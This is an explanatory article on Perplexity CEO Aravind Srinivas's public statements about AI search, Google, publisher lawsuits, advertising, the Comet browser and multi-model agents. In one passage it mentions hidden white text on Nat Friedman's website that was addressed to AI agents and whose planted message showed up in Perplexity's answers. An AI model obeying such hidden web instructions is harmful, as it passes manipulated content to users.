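# What Aravind Srinivas has said in interviews and talks about AI search, advertising, agents and AGI

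## Srinivas, Perplexity and the idea of an answer engine

Aravind Srinivas is an Indian computer scientist and the chief executive of Perplexity, a San Francisco company that runs an AI search service. He grew up in Chennai and studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. He told Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan on *The Aarthi & Sriram Show* that he missed a transfer into computer science there by 0.1 of a grade point. He earned a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, and did research at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain during his studies. He then worked at OpenAI for another year before founding Perplexity in August 2022 with Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski. Their search product launched on December 7, 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

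He gives a lot of interviews. The best known is his 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and the table below lists the other main ones. Two episodes of Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *In Search of Truth w/ Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity AI* and, seven months later, *Gunning for Google with Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas*, give the most detail on how the product works. Yarats joined him for No Priors' *How do we go from search engines to answer engines?*. TIME's profile *Aravind Srinivas* (2024) and Kahn's Fortune profile *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google killer* (2025) add some outside reporting. Both magazines disclose that they have revenue-sharing deals with Perplexity. Software made many of the podcast transcripts, and they contain errors (the OpenAI researcher John Schulman appears as "John Shillman", for example),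 so the exact wording of any one line may be unreliable.

| Date | Host or venue | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Cognitive Revolution (Nathan Labenz) | How the answer engine works, Google, artificial general intelligence |
| 2023 | No Priors (Elad Gil and Sarah Guo) | Founding, citation, hiring |
| October 2023 | The Cognitive Revolution | The search index, the future of links, who pays for search |
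| About late 2023 | *The Aarthi & Sriram Show* | His career, life inside OpenAI and DeepMind |
| May 2024 | TIME (in print that September) | Google, publishers, revenue sharing |
| October 2024 | TechCrunch Disrupt, San Francisco (Devin Coldewey) | Plagiarism, publishers, the cost of models |
| June 2025 | Oxford Union | AI and tradition |
| July 2025 | Fortune (Kahn) | Google, trust, the Comet browser |
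| March 2026 | All-In podcast | AI and lay-offs |

### How a question becomes an answer

A language model is a program that, after training on large amounts of text, produces text in reply to a prompt. That text can be plausible but false, which researchers call hallucination. In late 2022 ChatGPT also had no access to the web, so it could not provide recent information or sources for its claims. A search engine consults an index, a stored and ranked record of web pages, so its results are current and anyone can check them, but the reader still has to open the pages and find the answer. Srinivas's "answer engine" runs the search first and then has a language model write a short answer from the results, with footnotes to the pages. Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation.

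His favourite illustration is a problem he had himself. Perplexity's first engineer asked for health insurance, and Srinivas, who had never bothered to buy any, didn't understand terms like coinsurance. The founders had a bot in Slack, the workplace chat program, that ran only on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model. As he told The Cognitive Revolution in October 2023, the bot kept giving false answers about insurance. By his account, the team then added only search, by connecting the bot to Bing, and he could work out which plan to buy.

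By July 2025 Srinivas was telling the story differently, with Google at fault. In the version he gave Kahn, he asks Google first, gets advertisements and marketing pages, and only then tries a prototype that summarises websites and does well. Both versions can be true, since he may have tried everything available, but the 2023 one explains why models need sources, while the 2025 one is a pitch against Google. Neither includes the actual questions and answers, and by his own account Srinivas could not judge the answers unaided, so he needed links to check them.

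In March 2023 he took Labenz through what happens to a query:

1. Perplexity passes the user's question to a conventional search engine such as Google or Bing.
2. It takes the top few links from the results.
3. It extracts text from those pages. For a concise answer it uses only the short snippets. For a detailed one it uses the full pages and converts them into embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find the passages closest in meaning to the question.
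4. It gives the question and the text to a language model, which writes a summary with citations. The first version ran to about three sentences, and the model was supposed to include only what the links already contained.
5. The answer appears on screen word by word. The first release had made people wait four or five seconds for the whole thing, and streaming made the same delay feel shorter.

Labenz was puzzled by Perplexity's speed. Computing embeddings of the whole web in advance would explain it, but he quoted an OpenAI employee's estimate that this would cost about $50 million, and guessed that Perplexity hadn't done it. Srinivas replied that doing so wouldn't produce a good search engine. He said a ranking system also has to consider how recent a page is, whether its content has changed and whether the query concerns news, and that if embeddings were enough, somebody would have displaced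 Google long ago. This is why Perplexity, then a company of about ten people, was paying for search results from the firm it wanted to displace.

The citation rule comes from academic writing. Supervisors teach doctoral students to put nothing in a paper that they cannot reference, and Srinivas wanted a product that followed the same rule. On No Priors he called it citation-first, unlike a chatbot with references added later. Perplexity would run a search even if a user asked it who it was. Users could also remove a source they disliked and get a new answer.

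The rule is an instruction to a model, though, and models don't follow instructions perfectly. Srinivas conceded that rare queries still produced made-up claims. He also described a subtler failure, using his host, Elad Gil, as the example. Gil is a venture capitalist with a doctorate in biology, and because that combination is unusual, a model might take him for two people or blend him with an unrelated Elad Gil who is a doctor. Such an answer can be wrong even if every footnote points to an accurate page. Web pages can also be written to manipulate a model. Labenz brought up the investor Nat Friedman, who had hidden white text addressed to AI agents on his website, and whose planted message turned up in Perplexity's answers. Labenz raised this twice in the October 2023 interview, but Srinivas never addressed it.

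### The case against Google

Srinivas's argument that a start-up could take searches away from Google has four premises, and they are not equally good.

The first is that people want answers rather than links. Srinivas said at TechCrunch Disrupt in October 2024 that the median Google query is two or three words long and the median Perplexity query ten or eleven, according to Recall's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas on the rush toward an AI-curated web* (2024), a machine-made summary of the talk. So Perplexity's users ask full questions. This doesn't show that Google's users want to, because the people who move to an answer engine are presumably the ones who already think in questions. Srinivas had more or less conceded this a year earlier, when he told Labenz that most people type keywords and find it hard to phrase a question, and that this is why Google is "still king". He also accepted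 that people quite often just want to reach a particular website quickly.

In March 2023 Srinivas argued that a rival to Google still needed good search results, but no longer needed the best in the world by a wide margin, because a strong model could turn middling results into an excellent summary. He expected Google's lead to shrink for the first time, and enjoyed the fact that the cause was the transformer, a model design invented by Google's own researchers. But earlier in the same conversation he had said that the work of indexing and ranking was not going away, and by October he was telling The Cognitive Revolution that once good models are everywhere, the advantage goes to whoever owns the best data. Perplexity was by then building its own index, of perhaps a billion or ten billion pages out of a trillion on the web. The two positions are compatible if a small, well-chosen index is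 enough, but his emphasis had clearly moved. The risk of losing a supplier probably explains part of the change. When Labenz asked in March what would happen if Google cut off access to its results, Srinivas could only point to Bing and hope that Google would behave. In October he said that no single supplier could shut Perplexity down.

The premise about cost is the most concrete and has held up the worst. Srinivas said in March 2023 that Google handles billions of queries a day, and that running a language model on each would cost billions of dollars a year. His arithmetic is sound, since one extra cent per query, at one billion queries a day, comes to about $3.65 billion a year. But he also expected model prices to keep falling, and at Disrupt, by Recall's account, he said they were halving every four to five months. If he was right, the cost barrier was always temporary. Two years at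 that rate would cut the $3.65 billion by a factor of 28 to 64, to between $57 million and $130 million, which Google can easily afford.

Srinivas told TIME that Google's advertising business discourages it from putting AI into search. Google earns most of its money when people click on links, so an answer that makes the click unnecessary threatens its income. This is a serious argument, but he makes it partly in hindsight. He admitted to Kahn that the founders "didn't really understand" Google's dilemma when they started, and that he had expected Google to copy them.

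In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, which place a model-written summary above the links. Early summaries told some users that it was safe to eat rocks. In May 2025 Google announced AI Mode for American users, which works much like Perplexity. Srinivas had told Labenz in October 2023 that Google could not simply switch google.com over to AI answers. Taken literally, this still held in July 2025, when Kahn found that the landing page had not been overhauled. But it mattered less than Srinivas supposed, because Google could put the answers on the results page and keep the links underneath. Kahn also quotes Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who saw growth in clicks slow to 2% in early 2025 with no real effect on advertising revenue.

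Perplexity's usage in mid-2025 was too small to make it a Google killer. It reported around 230 million queries a month to TIME in 2024 and 780 million for May 2025, so it more than tripled in about a year. Google had 83.3 billion visits that same May, by Similarweb's estimate. Perplexity's queries were a little under 1% of that number, but one visit can include several searches, so the comparison probably overstates Perplexity's relative size. Google's share of search traffic fell below 90% at the end of 2024, for the first time in 15 years, but Kahn attributes that mainly to ChatGPT. Both companies have changed their products since mid-2025, when these numbers were current. The numbers support a modest version of the argument, that Google's size and income made it slow, which gave a small company about two years to establish itself.

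### Footnotes, copying and lost readers

Attribution is a hard problem for an answer engine because the engine depends on other people's pages and saves readers from visiting them. At Disrupt, the journalist Devin Coldewey asked Srinivas how Perplexity defines plagiarism. Srinivas had no definition ready and, according to Futurism, sighed and suggested that Coldewey ask Perplexity. He then argued that Perplexity always cites its sources and claims no ownership of the content. He said it finds material on the web, summarises it and shows where it came from, just as journalists, academics and students do.

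This is a reasonable answer about credit, though it hasn't always been true in practice. In June 2024 a new feature, Perplexity Pages, produced an article that matched parts of a Forbes story about the former Google chief Eric Schmidt word for word, with barely visible attribution. Srinivas said the feature had "rough edges". A product team can fix problems with credit, and according to TIME, Perplexity went on to display its sources more prominently.

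Someone who reproduces a whole article and names the author has not plagiarised it but may well have infringed the copyright. Britannica (2025), in its complaint against Perplexity, alleges that the copying begins well before any answer appears, when Perplexity copies web pages and feeds them to its retrieval system, and that it then repackages them, often verbatim or nearly so. Perplexity's main reply is that nobody owns facts. MediaPost's *Prayer for Relief* notes that Perplexity's lawyers open one motion with a 1991 Supreme Court decision to that effect. The principle is sound, but it protects a summary that takes only the facts, not an answer that also copies the sentences. In Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, lawyers say that news organisations suing over AI training have to show either that chatbots use their prose or that the practice dilutes the market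 for human journalism.

Srinivas's own statements weaken his case most on the subject of lost traffic. In October 2023, a year before Disrupt, he told Labenz that people "might not even have a reason to go" to the links on today's internet, and that the web would turn into something like a data feed for assistants. When Labenz asked how writers would then get paid, he said he didn't know. He has been fairly candid about this throughout, and in 2025 he told Kahn that Perplexity had been open with publishers that the new interface "will not send you as much traffic anymore." This undercuts his defence that Perplexity cites its sources, because a citation nobody clicks gives the publisher credit but no income. He gave TIME two replies to this in May 2024. The first was that a writer's real purpose is to reach people, so appearing in an answer earns "a brownie point". The second, and the only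 one that would pay a reporter, was that Perplexity might keep 75% of what it earned on a query and divide the rest among the sources, 5% each if there were five. At Disrupt, by Recall's summary, he added that people come to Perplexity to work out what the news means for them and go elsewhere to read it. The New York Times takes the opposite view, and its lawyers point to Perplexity's own tagline, "skip the links", as Bloomberg Law reported in *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026).

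The courts have not yet settled much of this. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or transfer it to California, but her order dealt with jurisdiction and venue, not copyright (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit*, 2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the case at the end of August 2026. Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued in September 2025, the Times and the Chicago Tribune that December, and CNN in May 2026. CNN's complaint also covers the building of Perplexity's search index and the false attribution of invented material to CNN, according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*.

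In a motion described in Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026), Perplexity argues that any infringing answer results from what the user typed and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity". It filed again in April 2026, and MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026) reports a further argument that the Supreme Court's recent decision in Cox v. Sony rules out holding the company liable for its users' infringement. The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity cannot blame users for the output of a system it built. In August Perplexity used much the same defence against CNN. This is the lawyers' position, and Srinivas may not put it that way himself, but it fits poorly with what he said at Disrupt. If Perplexity does what a journalist does, it writes the answers itself, and a journalist could not defend a copied paragraph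 in court by blaming the reader who asked the question.

Reddit's suit, filed in October 2025, has got further with a different claim, which concerns how Perplexity obtained the text. Reddit alleges that Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, took Reddit posts from Google's results pages by getting around SearchGuard, Google's barrier against automated scraping. In July 2026 the court let the claim proceed because, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains, Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself. The court has not yet made a finding on what Perplexity actually did. The claim concerns the first step of the process Srinivas described in March 2023, when he also named Reddit as one of the inspirations for the product.

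Publishers have had less success against Google's own AI answers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* that on September 30, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the suits by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, ruling that their claims "fail to get out of the starting gate." Radar Digital's *New York Times sues Brave over content used in AI*, from November 2026, reports that the Times and others are meanwhile suing Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, and accuse it of selling their journalism to AI companies. The complaint names Perplexity, but not as a defendant.

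## How his position on advertising changed

Perplexity has to pay for models and servers, and it now pays some of its publishers. The money can come from readers or advertisers, and Srinivas has favoured each at different times. Some of the main statements come from his colleagues, so the table names each speaker.

| Date | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Srinivas | Advertising once traffic is large, probably no subscriptions |
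| March 2023 | Srinivas | Sponsored links are the obvious option, but payment must not change answers |
| October 2023 | Srinivas | Charge users directly, with room for advertising that doesn't feel like advertising |
| November 2024 | Perplexity | Sponsored questions, to help pay publishers |
| April 2025 | Srinivas | Subscriptions first, and advertising only if it is highly personalised |
| October 2025 | Jessica Chan, head of publisher partnerships | No new advertisers |
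| February 2026 | Unnamed executives | No advertising, and no plans to bring it back |

### From advertising to subscriptions

In his early 2023 interview with No Priors, Srinivas expected to avoid subscriptions because he thought a paid product would never succeed if Google or Microsoft offered something even 80% as good for free. He preferred to sell advertising once hundreds of millions of people used the site, but to keep it out of the core search product. He thought Facebook had kept advertising out of its core product and Google had not. His co-founder Yarats added that an answer engine would produce fewer clicks, but each would be worth more because the advertisement could be better targeted. Srinivas also suggested a paid version of Perplexity's browser extension, despite his doubts about subscriptions.

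In March 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that sponsored links were "the most obvious thing you can try". But he ruled out letting companies pay to be cited, because the answers would get worse and Perplexity would lose its users' trust. He also had a vaguer idea for a platform where people pay for truth instead of for display, which he admitted would be very hard to build. He didn't explain who would pay, or what would stop them from influencing what counted as true.

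Perplexity had no user accounts yet, but he said that once people signed in and handed over their data, the company would have to be very responsible with it and avoid Facebook's "growth hack mentality". Yet Facebook was also his model for where to put advertisements. It's hard to follow that model without treating users as Facebook does, since Facebook can advertise outside search largely because it knows enough about people to choose an advertisement without a query.

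By October 2023 Perplexity had a subscription, Pro, with unlimited use of its more thorough search mode, a choice of GPT-4 or Claude 2, and unlimited file uploads. When Labenz suggested that the company would stay with subscriptions and probably not go into advertising, Srinivas answered "100%". He argued, following Jeff Bezos, that a company whose users are its customers can serve both them and its shareholders. Google's customers, by contrast, are advertisers. He cited an internal email in which a Google advertising executive pressed a search executive for more advertisements to meet a quarterly target, and said a search company should spend that time fixing bad queries.

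This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't address his earlier worry about free rivals. He also qualified it in the same reply to The Cognitive Revolution, where he praised Instagram, on which he doesn't even notice that the ads are ads, and asked, "What if the whole question is an ad?"

### A paid question about a concert

He gave the example of someone who searches for a concert. Perplexity might suggest questions about the band's other shows or events suited to the person's age, and he said "these people might pay me for being one of the URLs I index."

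Suppose a user asks when a band is playing in Chicago. Below its answer, Perplexity shows a question, paid for by a promoter, about the band's other dates that month. If Perplexity labels the question as sponsored and searches for the answer as usual, the payment affects only what the user thinks to ask next, and the answer can still point to a cheaper ticket from another seller. This approach is defensible, but the promoter still chooses the subject, and no promoter will sponsor a question about whether the tickets are overpriced.

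Paying for a place in the index is much worse. If the promoter has paid to have its page in the index and a rival seller's page isn't there, the model can summarise its sources faithfully and still produce an answer that the promoter bought. That is very close to what Srinivas had ruled out in March. He was thinking aloud, and may only have meant that the promoter's link would appear somewhere on the page. But his admiration for advertisements that people don't notice makes the problem harder, because readers can't discount an advertisement they don't recognise as one.

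Earlier in the same interview, Labenz said he had asked Perplexity whether he was too old to see the singer Ashnikko in concert. It looked into the demographics of her fans, and its answer made him feel he could go. He thought the question probably had no single true answer. Payment from a ticket seller would do the most damage on a question like this, because nobody could check the answer.

Perplexity launched the safer half of the idea. Nieman Lab reported in July 2024 that the company planned to let brands sponsor suggested follow-up questions at the bottom of an answer and to share revenue with publishers. Tests began that November, and Search Engine Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions* names Indeed, Whole Foods and the agencies Universal McCann and PMG among the first participants. According to PPC Land, Perplexity said that it labelled the questions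 and that its own technology, not the advertiser, produced the answers.

Perplexity said it turned to advertising because subscriptions alone did not bring in enough money to sustain payments to publishers. Srinivas did not give this explanation in an interview, but it is compatible with most of what he had said, since users could pay for the product while advertisers paid for the journalism. Still, advertisers were now the second set of customers he had warned of a year earlier. Perplexity told them in its pitch deck that 80% of its users had an undergraduate degree and 65% worked in high-income professions.

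### What the browser was for

On April 23, 2025, Srinivas appeared on the technology podcast TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas on the AI voice assistant race* (2025), he still opposed sponsored results inside answers and put subscriptions first. He accepted advertising only if it drew on a detailed memory of the user. He again used Instagram as his benchmark, saying that engagement there falls when the ads disappear. Perplexity couldn't match that with the data it had, because most of its queries were about work and revealed little about the user.

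Comet, the browser that Perplexity released that July, would help fill the gap with data on purchases, browsing habits and location. Engadget's *Perplexity is building a browser in part to collect customer data* quotes Srinivas as saying that Perplexity wanted data from "outside the app" to understand its users better. "We plan to use all the context to build a better user profile", he said, adding that Perplexity could perhaps show some advertisements in its Discover feed.

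The press reaction was hostile. Futurism picked out his claim that users would probably trust sponsored content if it was "super personalized", and heise online's *Perplexity wants to know more about you than Google* compared his ambitions with Google's market power. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Upcoming Browser Plans to Track Your Entire Digital Life* overstated his plan by saying Perplexity would track users outside the browser as well as in it. Srinivas had spoken of getting data from "outside the app", and he proposed to get it through the browser. He had also called data one of the "other reasons" for building the browser. That same month he told The Verge, in *Perplexity’s CEO on fighting Google and the coming AI browser war*, that a browser might be the best way to build agents.

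*Perplexity's Comet browser raises privacy questions over data collection* (2025), a later criticism, contrasts Comet with Safari and Firefox, which restrict cross-site tracking by default. The contrast in attitude is fair, but those protections mainly stop outside companies from following a person between websites. Because Comet itself handles every page a person visits, Perplexity could still build the profile that Srinivas described even if the browser blocked every tracker.

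He replied on X the next day. The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity CEO, Aravind Srinivas clarifies on reports* (2025) quotes him calling TechCrunch's article "low effort clickbait". He said the hosts had asked a hypothetical question, that an assistant needs memory whether or not it carries advertising, and that users could refuse personalisation. According to Beebom, he described three settings: no memory, memory without advertising, and memory with advertising. He ruled out the last for the foreseeable future.

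Srinivas could fairly call his remarks about advertising hypothetical, because he had said "maybe" and "could". That description doesn't fit what he said about the profile. People don't usually say "we plan to" about a hypothetical, and in his reply he defended the profile instead of withdrawing it.

### Whether the two accounts fit together

Three months later he sounded much more protective of users' data. In *Perplexity’s CEO on why the browser is AI’s killer app*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, Heath asked whether Perplexity would see or train on the data users bring over from Chrome. Srinivas said no. If someone asks Comet to reorder a magnesium supplement from Amazon, he said, the agent looks at the order history for that one prompt. He said Perplexity does not store the whole history on its servers, and users can have their prompts deleted.

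Both accounts can be true, because they are mostly about different data. To reorder the magnesium, the agent reads the purchase history on the user's computer and passes what it needs to a model. Srinivas told Heath that the strongest models run on the server, so some of this data leaves the computer, and Perplexity may keep some of it. He denied storing an "entire Amazon history", but that doesn't rule out storing part of it. Users have to choose deletion, so Perplexity presumably keeps their prompts otherwise. A one-line profile recording that a user buys magnesium every month would be enough for a supplement seller, and Perplexity could keep that line without storing the full history.

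If the agent's view of personal data really ends with each prompt, that data can't also feed a profile, which has to last from one prompt to the next. Yet in the same interview Srinivas called the browser the only way to build "true personalization, memory, and context". Either that memory comes from the prompts alone or there is an exception he didn't mention. Neither Heath nor Srinivas brought up advertising profiles, although *Perplexity's Comet browser raises privacy questions over data collection* cites the episode as a second discussion of his April remarks.

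That October he set a higher standard for privacy. If a model ran on the user's own laptop, he said in remarks that appear in Founderboat's *Aravind Srinivas CEO Perplexity AI* (2025), "we can guarantee full privacy", because the agent's data would not have to go to any server. He thought this might be possible in a year or two, which implies that Perplexity couldn't offer the full guarantee yet. Even a local model would protect only the data used for tasks, and Perplexity could still use the browser to build a profile of the user.

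### Two thousand dollars for one prompt

If users are to replace advertisers, some of them will have to pay a lot. In his introduction to the Decoder interview, Heath said Srinivas expects people to pay thousands of dollars for a single prompt. Srinivas himself was more careful, suggesting $20 for a recruiting task in which an agent would find every Stanford graduate who has ever worked at Anthropic, collect their email addresses and draft a personal message to each. He also described a company planning an Instagram advertisement, which might want an agent to study similar brands' campaigns or compare the prices of a hundred keywords. He asked whether $2,000 wouldn't be worth it if the work helped the company make "a few million bucks".

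It would, if the agent could do the job and the customer could know the gain in advance. On a gain of $3 million, $2,000 is less than 0.1%. But the gain only sets the most a customer would sensibly pay. The price also depends on what competitors charge, and on TBPN Srinivas had predicted that no laboratory would keep a lead in model quality for more than a few weeks. If several companies can sell the same work, its price should fall towards the cost of running the models. Srinivas had a similar worry in 2023 about competition from free rivals.

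Perplexity was also not yet ready to sell either task. Srinivas said Comet could do only parts of the recruiting job, and he expected it to manage the rest within six months to a year. The customer in his example of a $2,000 prompt is an advertiser. At the time, Perplexity charged $200 a month for the subscription that included Comet, so that one prompt would have cost as much as ten months' subscription.

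### The end of the programme

Perplexity soon turned to subscriptions instead of advertising to fund its payments to publishers. In August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a subscription that would give publishers 80% of its revenue. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reports that the company set aside $42.5 million for the first participants, with the money coming from Comet Plus and its other subscriptions. Nine months earlier, Perplexity had said that subscriptions alone could not support such payments.

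The advertising business was meanwhile making little progress. Its head, Taz Patel, left at the end of August after nine months. One executive told Digiday that they had tried to work with Patel on behalf of three clients and never got a meeting. Perplexity had accepted fewer than 0.5% of the brands that applied, according to Campaign Asia's *Perplexity pulls the plug on ads, citing trust concerns for AI*. *Ads in Perplexity*, a post by the marketing vendor Ryze, cites The Information as reporting that Perplexity made $20,000 from advertising in 2024, out of $34 million in total revenue. The advertising figure is second-hand and covers only the programme's first weeks. If these numbers are roughly right, subscriptions had already done far better than Srinivas feared in early 2023.

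In October 2025 Jessica Chan told an industry conference in New York that Perplexity was taking no new advertisers and had no current plans for advertising in Comet. Existing sponsored questions stayed up. MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers* gives her reason as not wanting to overwhelm users too quickly, while EMARKETER's *Perplexity steps away from its advertising goals without measurable monetization results* attributes the decision to trouble making money from AI search.

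The Financial Times reported Perplexity's full withdrawal from advertising in February 2026. EMARKETER quotes an unnamed executive from that report, who said that with advertising "a user would just start doubting everything". This is stricter than the rule Srinivas set in March 2023. He had objected to payments that change an answer, while the executive thought that even a clearly labelled advertisement could make people doubt an honest answer. The executive may well be right, but Perplexity let in so few advertisers that its own programme is weak evidence either way. The advertising business was also so small that it was easy to give up.

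As of that report, Perplexity had no plans to bring back advertising. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* adds that the company might reconsider, or might "never ever need to do ads". The report does not attribute any of this to Srinivas.

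## Commodity models, browsers and agents

Perplexity rents many of its models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell assistants of their own, so it needs to offer subscribers something its suppliers don't. Srinivas's answer has been much the same since 2023. He thinks language models are becoming a commodity that buyers can get from several sellers without caring much which one. If so, the profit moves to whatever is scarce around the model, but he has been less consistent about what that is.

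In October 2023, Srinivas told The Cognitive Revolution that a well-chosen search index was already "a huge moat". A company needs an index to build a product and a product to build an index, and he thought Perplexity had somehow escaped that circle. But he also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were building their own indexes, so the advantage was probably limited.

By July 2025 Srinivas was emphasizing the browser, which he told Heath was "bigger than chat" and "the only way to build agents", AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. He still considered search necessary, saying nobody could build Comet, Perplexity's browser, without first building Perplexity, just as nobody could have built Chrome without Google.

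In 2026 Srinivas began to describe the product as the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, rules and working loop. "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool", he told Goldman (2026) in February, in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*. He later told CNBC much the same, according to NeuronFeed's *AI companies shift focus from model size to cost and task optimization*. The topics listed for his interview on the podcast 20VC, released on June 15, 2026, included "The Model Is NOT The Product" and "Why Search Is Not the Future of AI", though these headings are the host's.

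The asset Srinivas calls valuable is always the one Perplexity has just launched or is about to launch, which could seem self-serving. But his later answers mostly include the earlier ones, since an agent still has to search and often has to use web pages.

### How interchangeable the models are

Models from several companies can be equally good and still not good enough for a particular job. In July 2025 Comet's agent could not reliably finish long tasks, and Srinivas told Heath that he was "betting on progress in reasoning models" to fix it, perhaps with GPT-5 or Claude 4.5. He compared this to 2022, when the founders had bet that better models, together with a good index, would make hallucination "basically nonexistent". By his account, then, much of Perplexity's improvement came from other companies' work, and Perplexity was relying on their models to improve further, which buyers of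 a commodity don't usually do.

His position is still coherent. He needs models to keep improving without any single supplier owning the improvement. If he was right on TBPN in April 2025 that no laboratory keeps a lead for more than a few weeks, Perplexity can buy whichever model is best at the moment. The plan fails if one laboratory pulls ahead and keeps its best model for its own agent.

Srinivas told Goldman that he wasn't worried about suppliers limiting access, that Anthropic and Google had congratulated him on his new product, and that Perplexity would adapt if anything changed. But congratulations don't guarantee access, and the suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic sells the coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex. Srinivas told Heath that Comet might become something like Claude Code "for life", and said people were paying $1,000 a month for Claude Code itself. His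 best example of a valuable harness therefore comes from a company that also makes the model inside it.

The new product, Perplexity Computer, launched on February 25, 2026. It splits a long job into parts and sends each part to one of 19 models. At launch it used Claude Opus 4.6 for coding and for directing the work, Google's Gemini for deep research, xAI's Grok for quick, light tasks and ChatGPT 5.2 for recalling long material. VentureBeat's *Perplexity launches Computer AI agent that coordinates 19 models* describes the company's thesis as the view that models are specialising rather than turning into general-purpose commodities. This is close to the opposite of what Srinivas said in 2023, but it fits his explanation to Goldman, in which he compared the 19 models to a team of people with different strengths.

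The two ideas are in tension. If models were interchangeable, Perplexity would have no reason to choose among 19 of them and would send everything to the cheapest. Differences between models make choosing among them more valuable but weaken Perplexity's bargaining power. Both ideas can be true to a degree if the models are different enough to be worth choosing between and similar enough that Perplexity could do without any one of them, but that is a weaker claim than commoditization.

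The idea that users don't care which model answers has a similar problem, because many of Perplexity's enterprise users evidently do. Srinivas said in 2023, sensibly, that a good product should make that choice for the user. But Perplexity was then selling the choice between GPT-4 and Claude 2 as a benefit of its Pro subscription, and in 2026 he said that more than half of its enterprise users pick several models within one working day. That figure is good evidence that they want access to many models, but not that they think the models are the same.

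In July 2025 Srinivas hoped Perplexity would reach $1 billion in revenue in three or four years. 20VC put its annualised revenue at well over $500 million in June 2026, triple the level at the start of the year. In November Srinivas said it had just passed $1 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a one-line wire report. Annualised revenue projects a recent period over a whole year, so it isn't quite the same as the revenue he was hoping for, but the growth is still much faster than he had planned for. These figures don't show how much of customers' money Perplexity keeps and how much it passes on to the companies that make the models.

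### Why Perplexity trains models

Even if models are a commodity, Srinivas thought in October 2023 that Perplexity had to make its own to survive. "There's no other option, basically", he told The Cognitive Revolution. He explained that a company renting a graphics processor for x dollars an hour might charge 2x for the use of a model running on it, so a start-up that buys all its answers this way pays somebody else's margin on every query. Labenz summed up the plan as replacing every rented part with Perplexity's own version until the company was self-sufficient, and Srinivas agreed. Perplexity, which then had 25 to 30 employees, had started by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to replace GPT-4 in one component of its more thorough search mode. This saved money but left it dependent on OpenAI.

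His reasons in 2026 were cost and accuracy. On April 22 Srinivas (2026) announced on X that Perplexity had post-trained a model on top of Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Post-training is further training of a finished model for particular work. He called the result Pareto optimal on accuracy and cost, meaning that no competing model in the comparison was better on one measure without being worse on the other. The new model both decided which tool to call and wrote the summary, jobs that Perplexity had previously given to separate models. He said it served everyday queries more cost-efficiently than GPT or Claude Sonnet, already handled "a significant chunk" of daily traffic, and would soon take all the default traffic.

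This falls short of the self-sufficiency he described in 2023, because Alibaba did the expensive initial training. It may be enough in practice, since Perplexity runs the model on its own platform and no supplier can switch it off. It is also the best evidence for his commodity argument, because a free model with some extra training now competes with the leading laboratories' products on ordinary search answers.

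Evidence from harder tasks is less favourable. Perplexity's Computer launched with an Anthropic model directing the other 18 models, so Perplexity was paying Anthropic for much of the orchestration that Srinivas calls the product.

### From "you cannot build a browser" to Comet

In October 2023, well before he built a browser, Srinivas thought the people advising him to build one were wrong. He imagined opening a MacBook to a single box that takes the user wherever the task requires, and wondered whether Chrome needed to exist. "You probably need to build an operating system", he told The Cognitive Revolution. "You cannot build a browser anymore." He added that Perplexity was in no position to build an operating system either, because device makers such as Apple control how people get one. He was content for Perplexity to be an assistant on other companies' platforms.

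In April 2025, before Comet's release, he described a browser as "essentially a containerized operating system" in *Perplexity’s CEO on fighting Google and the coming AI browser war*. It could open hidden tabs in services where the user had already logged in, read the pages and act on them. He still wanted an operating system, but he couldn't distribute one, and anyone can download a browser. He had earlier ruled out a browser, so this was a reversal.

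Distribution remained a problem. Srinivas told Heath that Google's agreements make Chrome the default on Android phones, that Windows laptops come with Microsoft's Edge, and that getting manufacturers to change this would be "extremely hard". He hoped to start with Perplexity's existing 30 to 40 million users, and said that winning even 1% of Chrome's users would be a massive victory.

Srinivas argues for the browser because it already provides what an agent needs to carry out a task from start to finish. The agent needs context, such as the user's email, calendar and past orders, most of which sits inside other companies' apps. It must be logged in to those apps, or it will keep stopping to ask for passwords, and it must be able to click, type and send there. Because no agent is foolproof, a person must also be able to watch it, stop it and finish the job by hand. A browser holds the logins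 and lets the person and the agent use the same pages in the same way. Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, so that new users could bring over their existing logins and extensions with one click.

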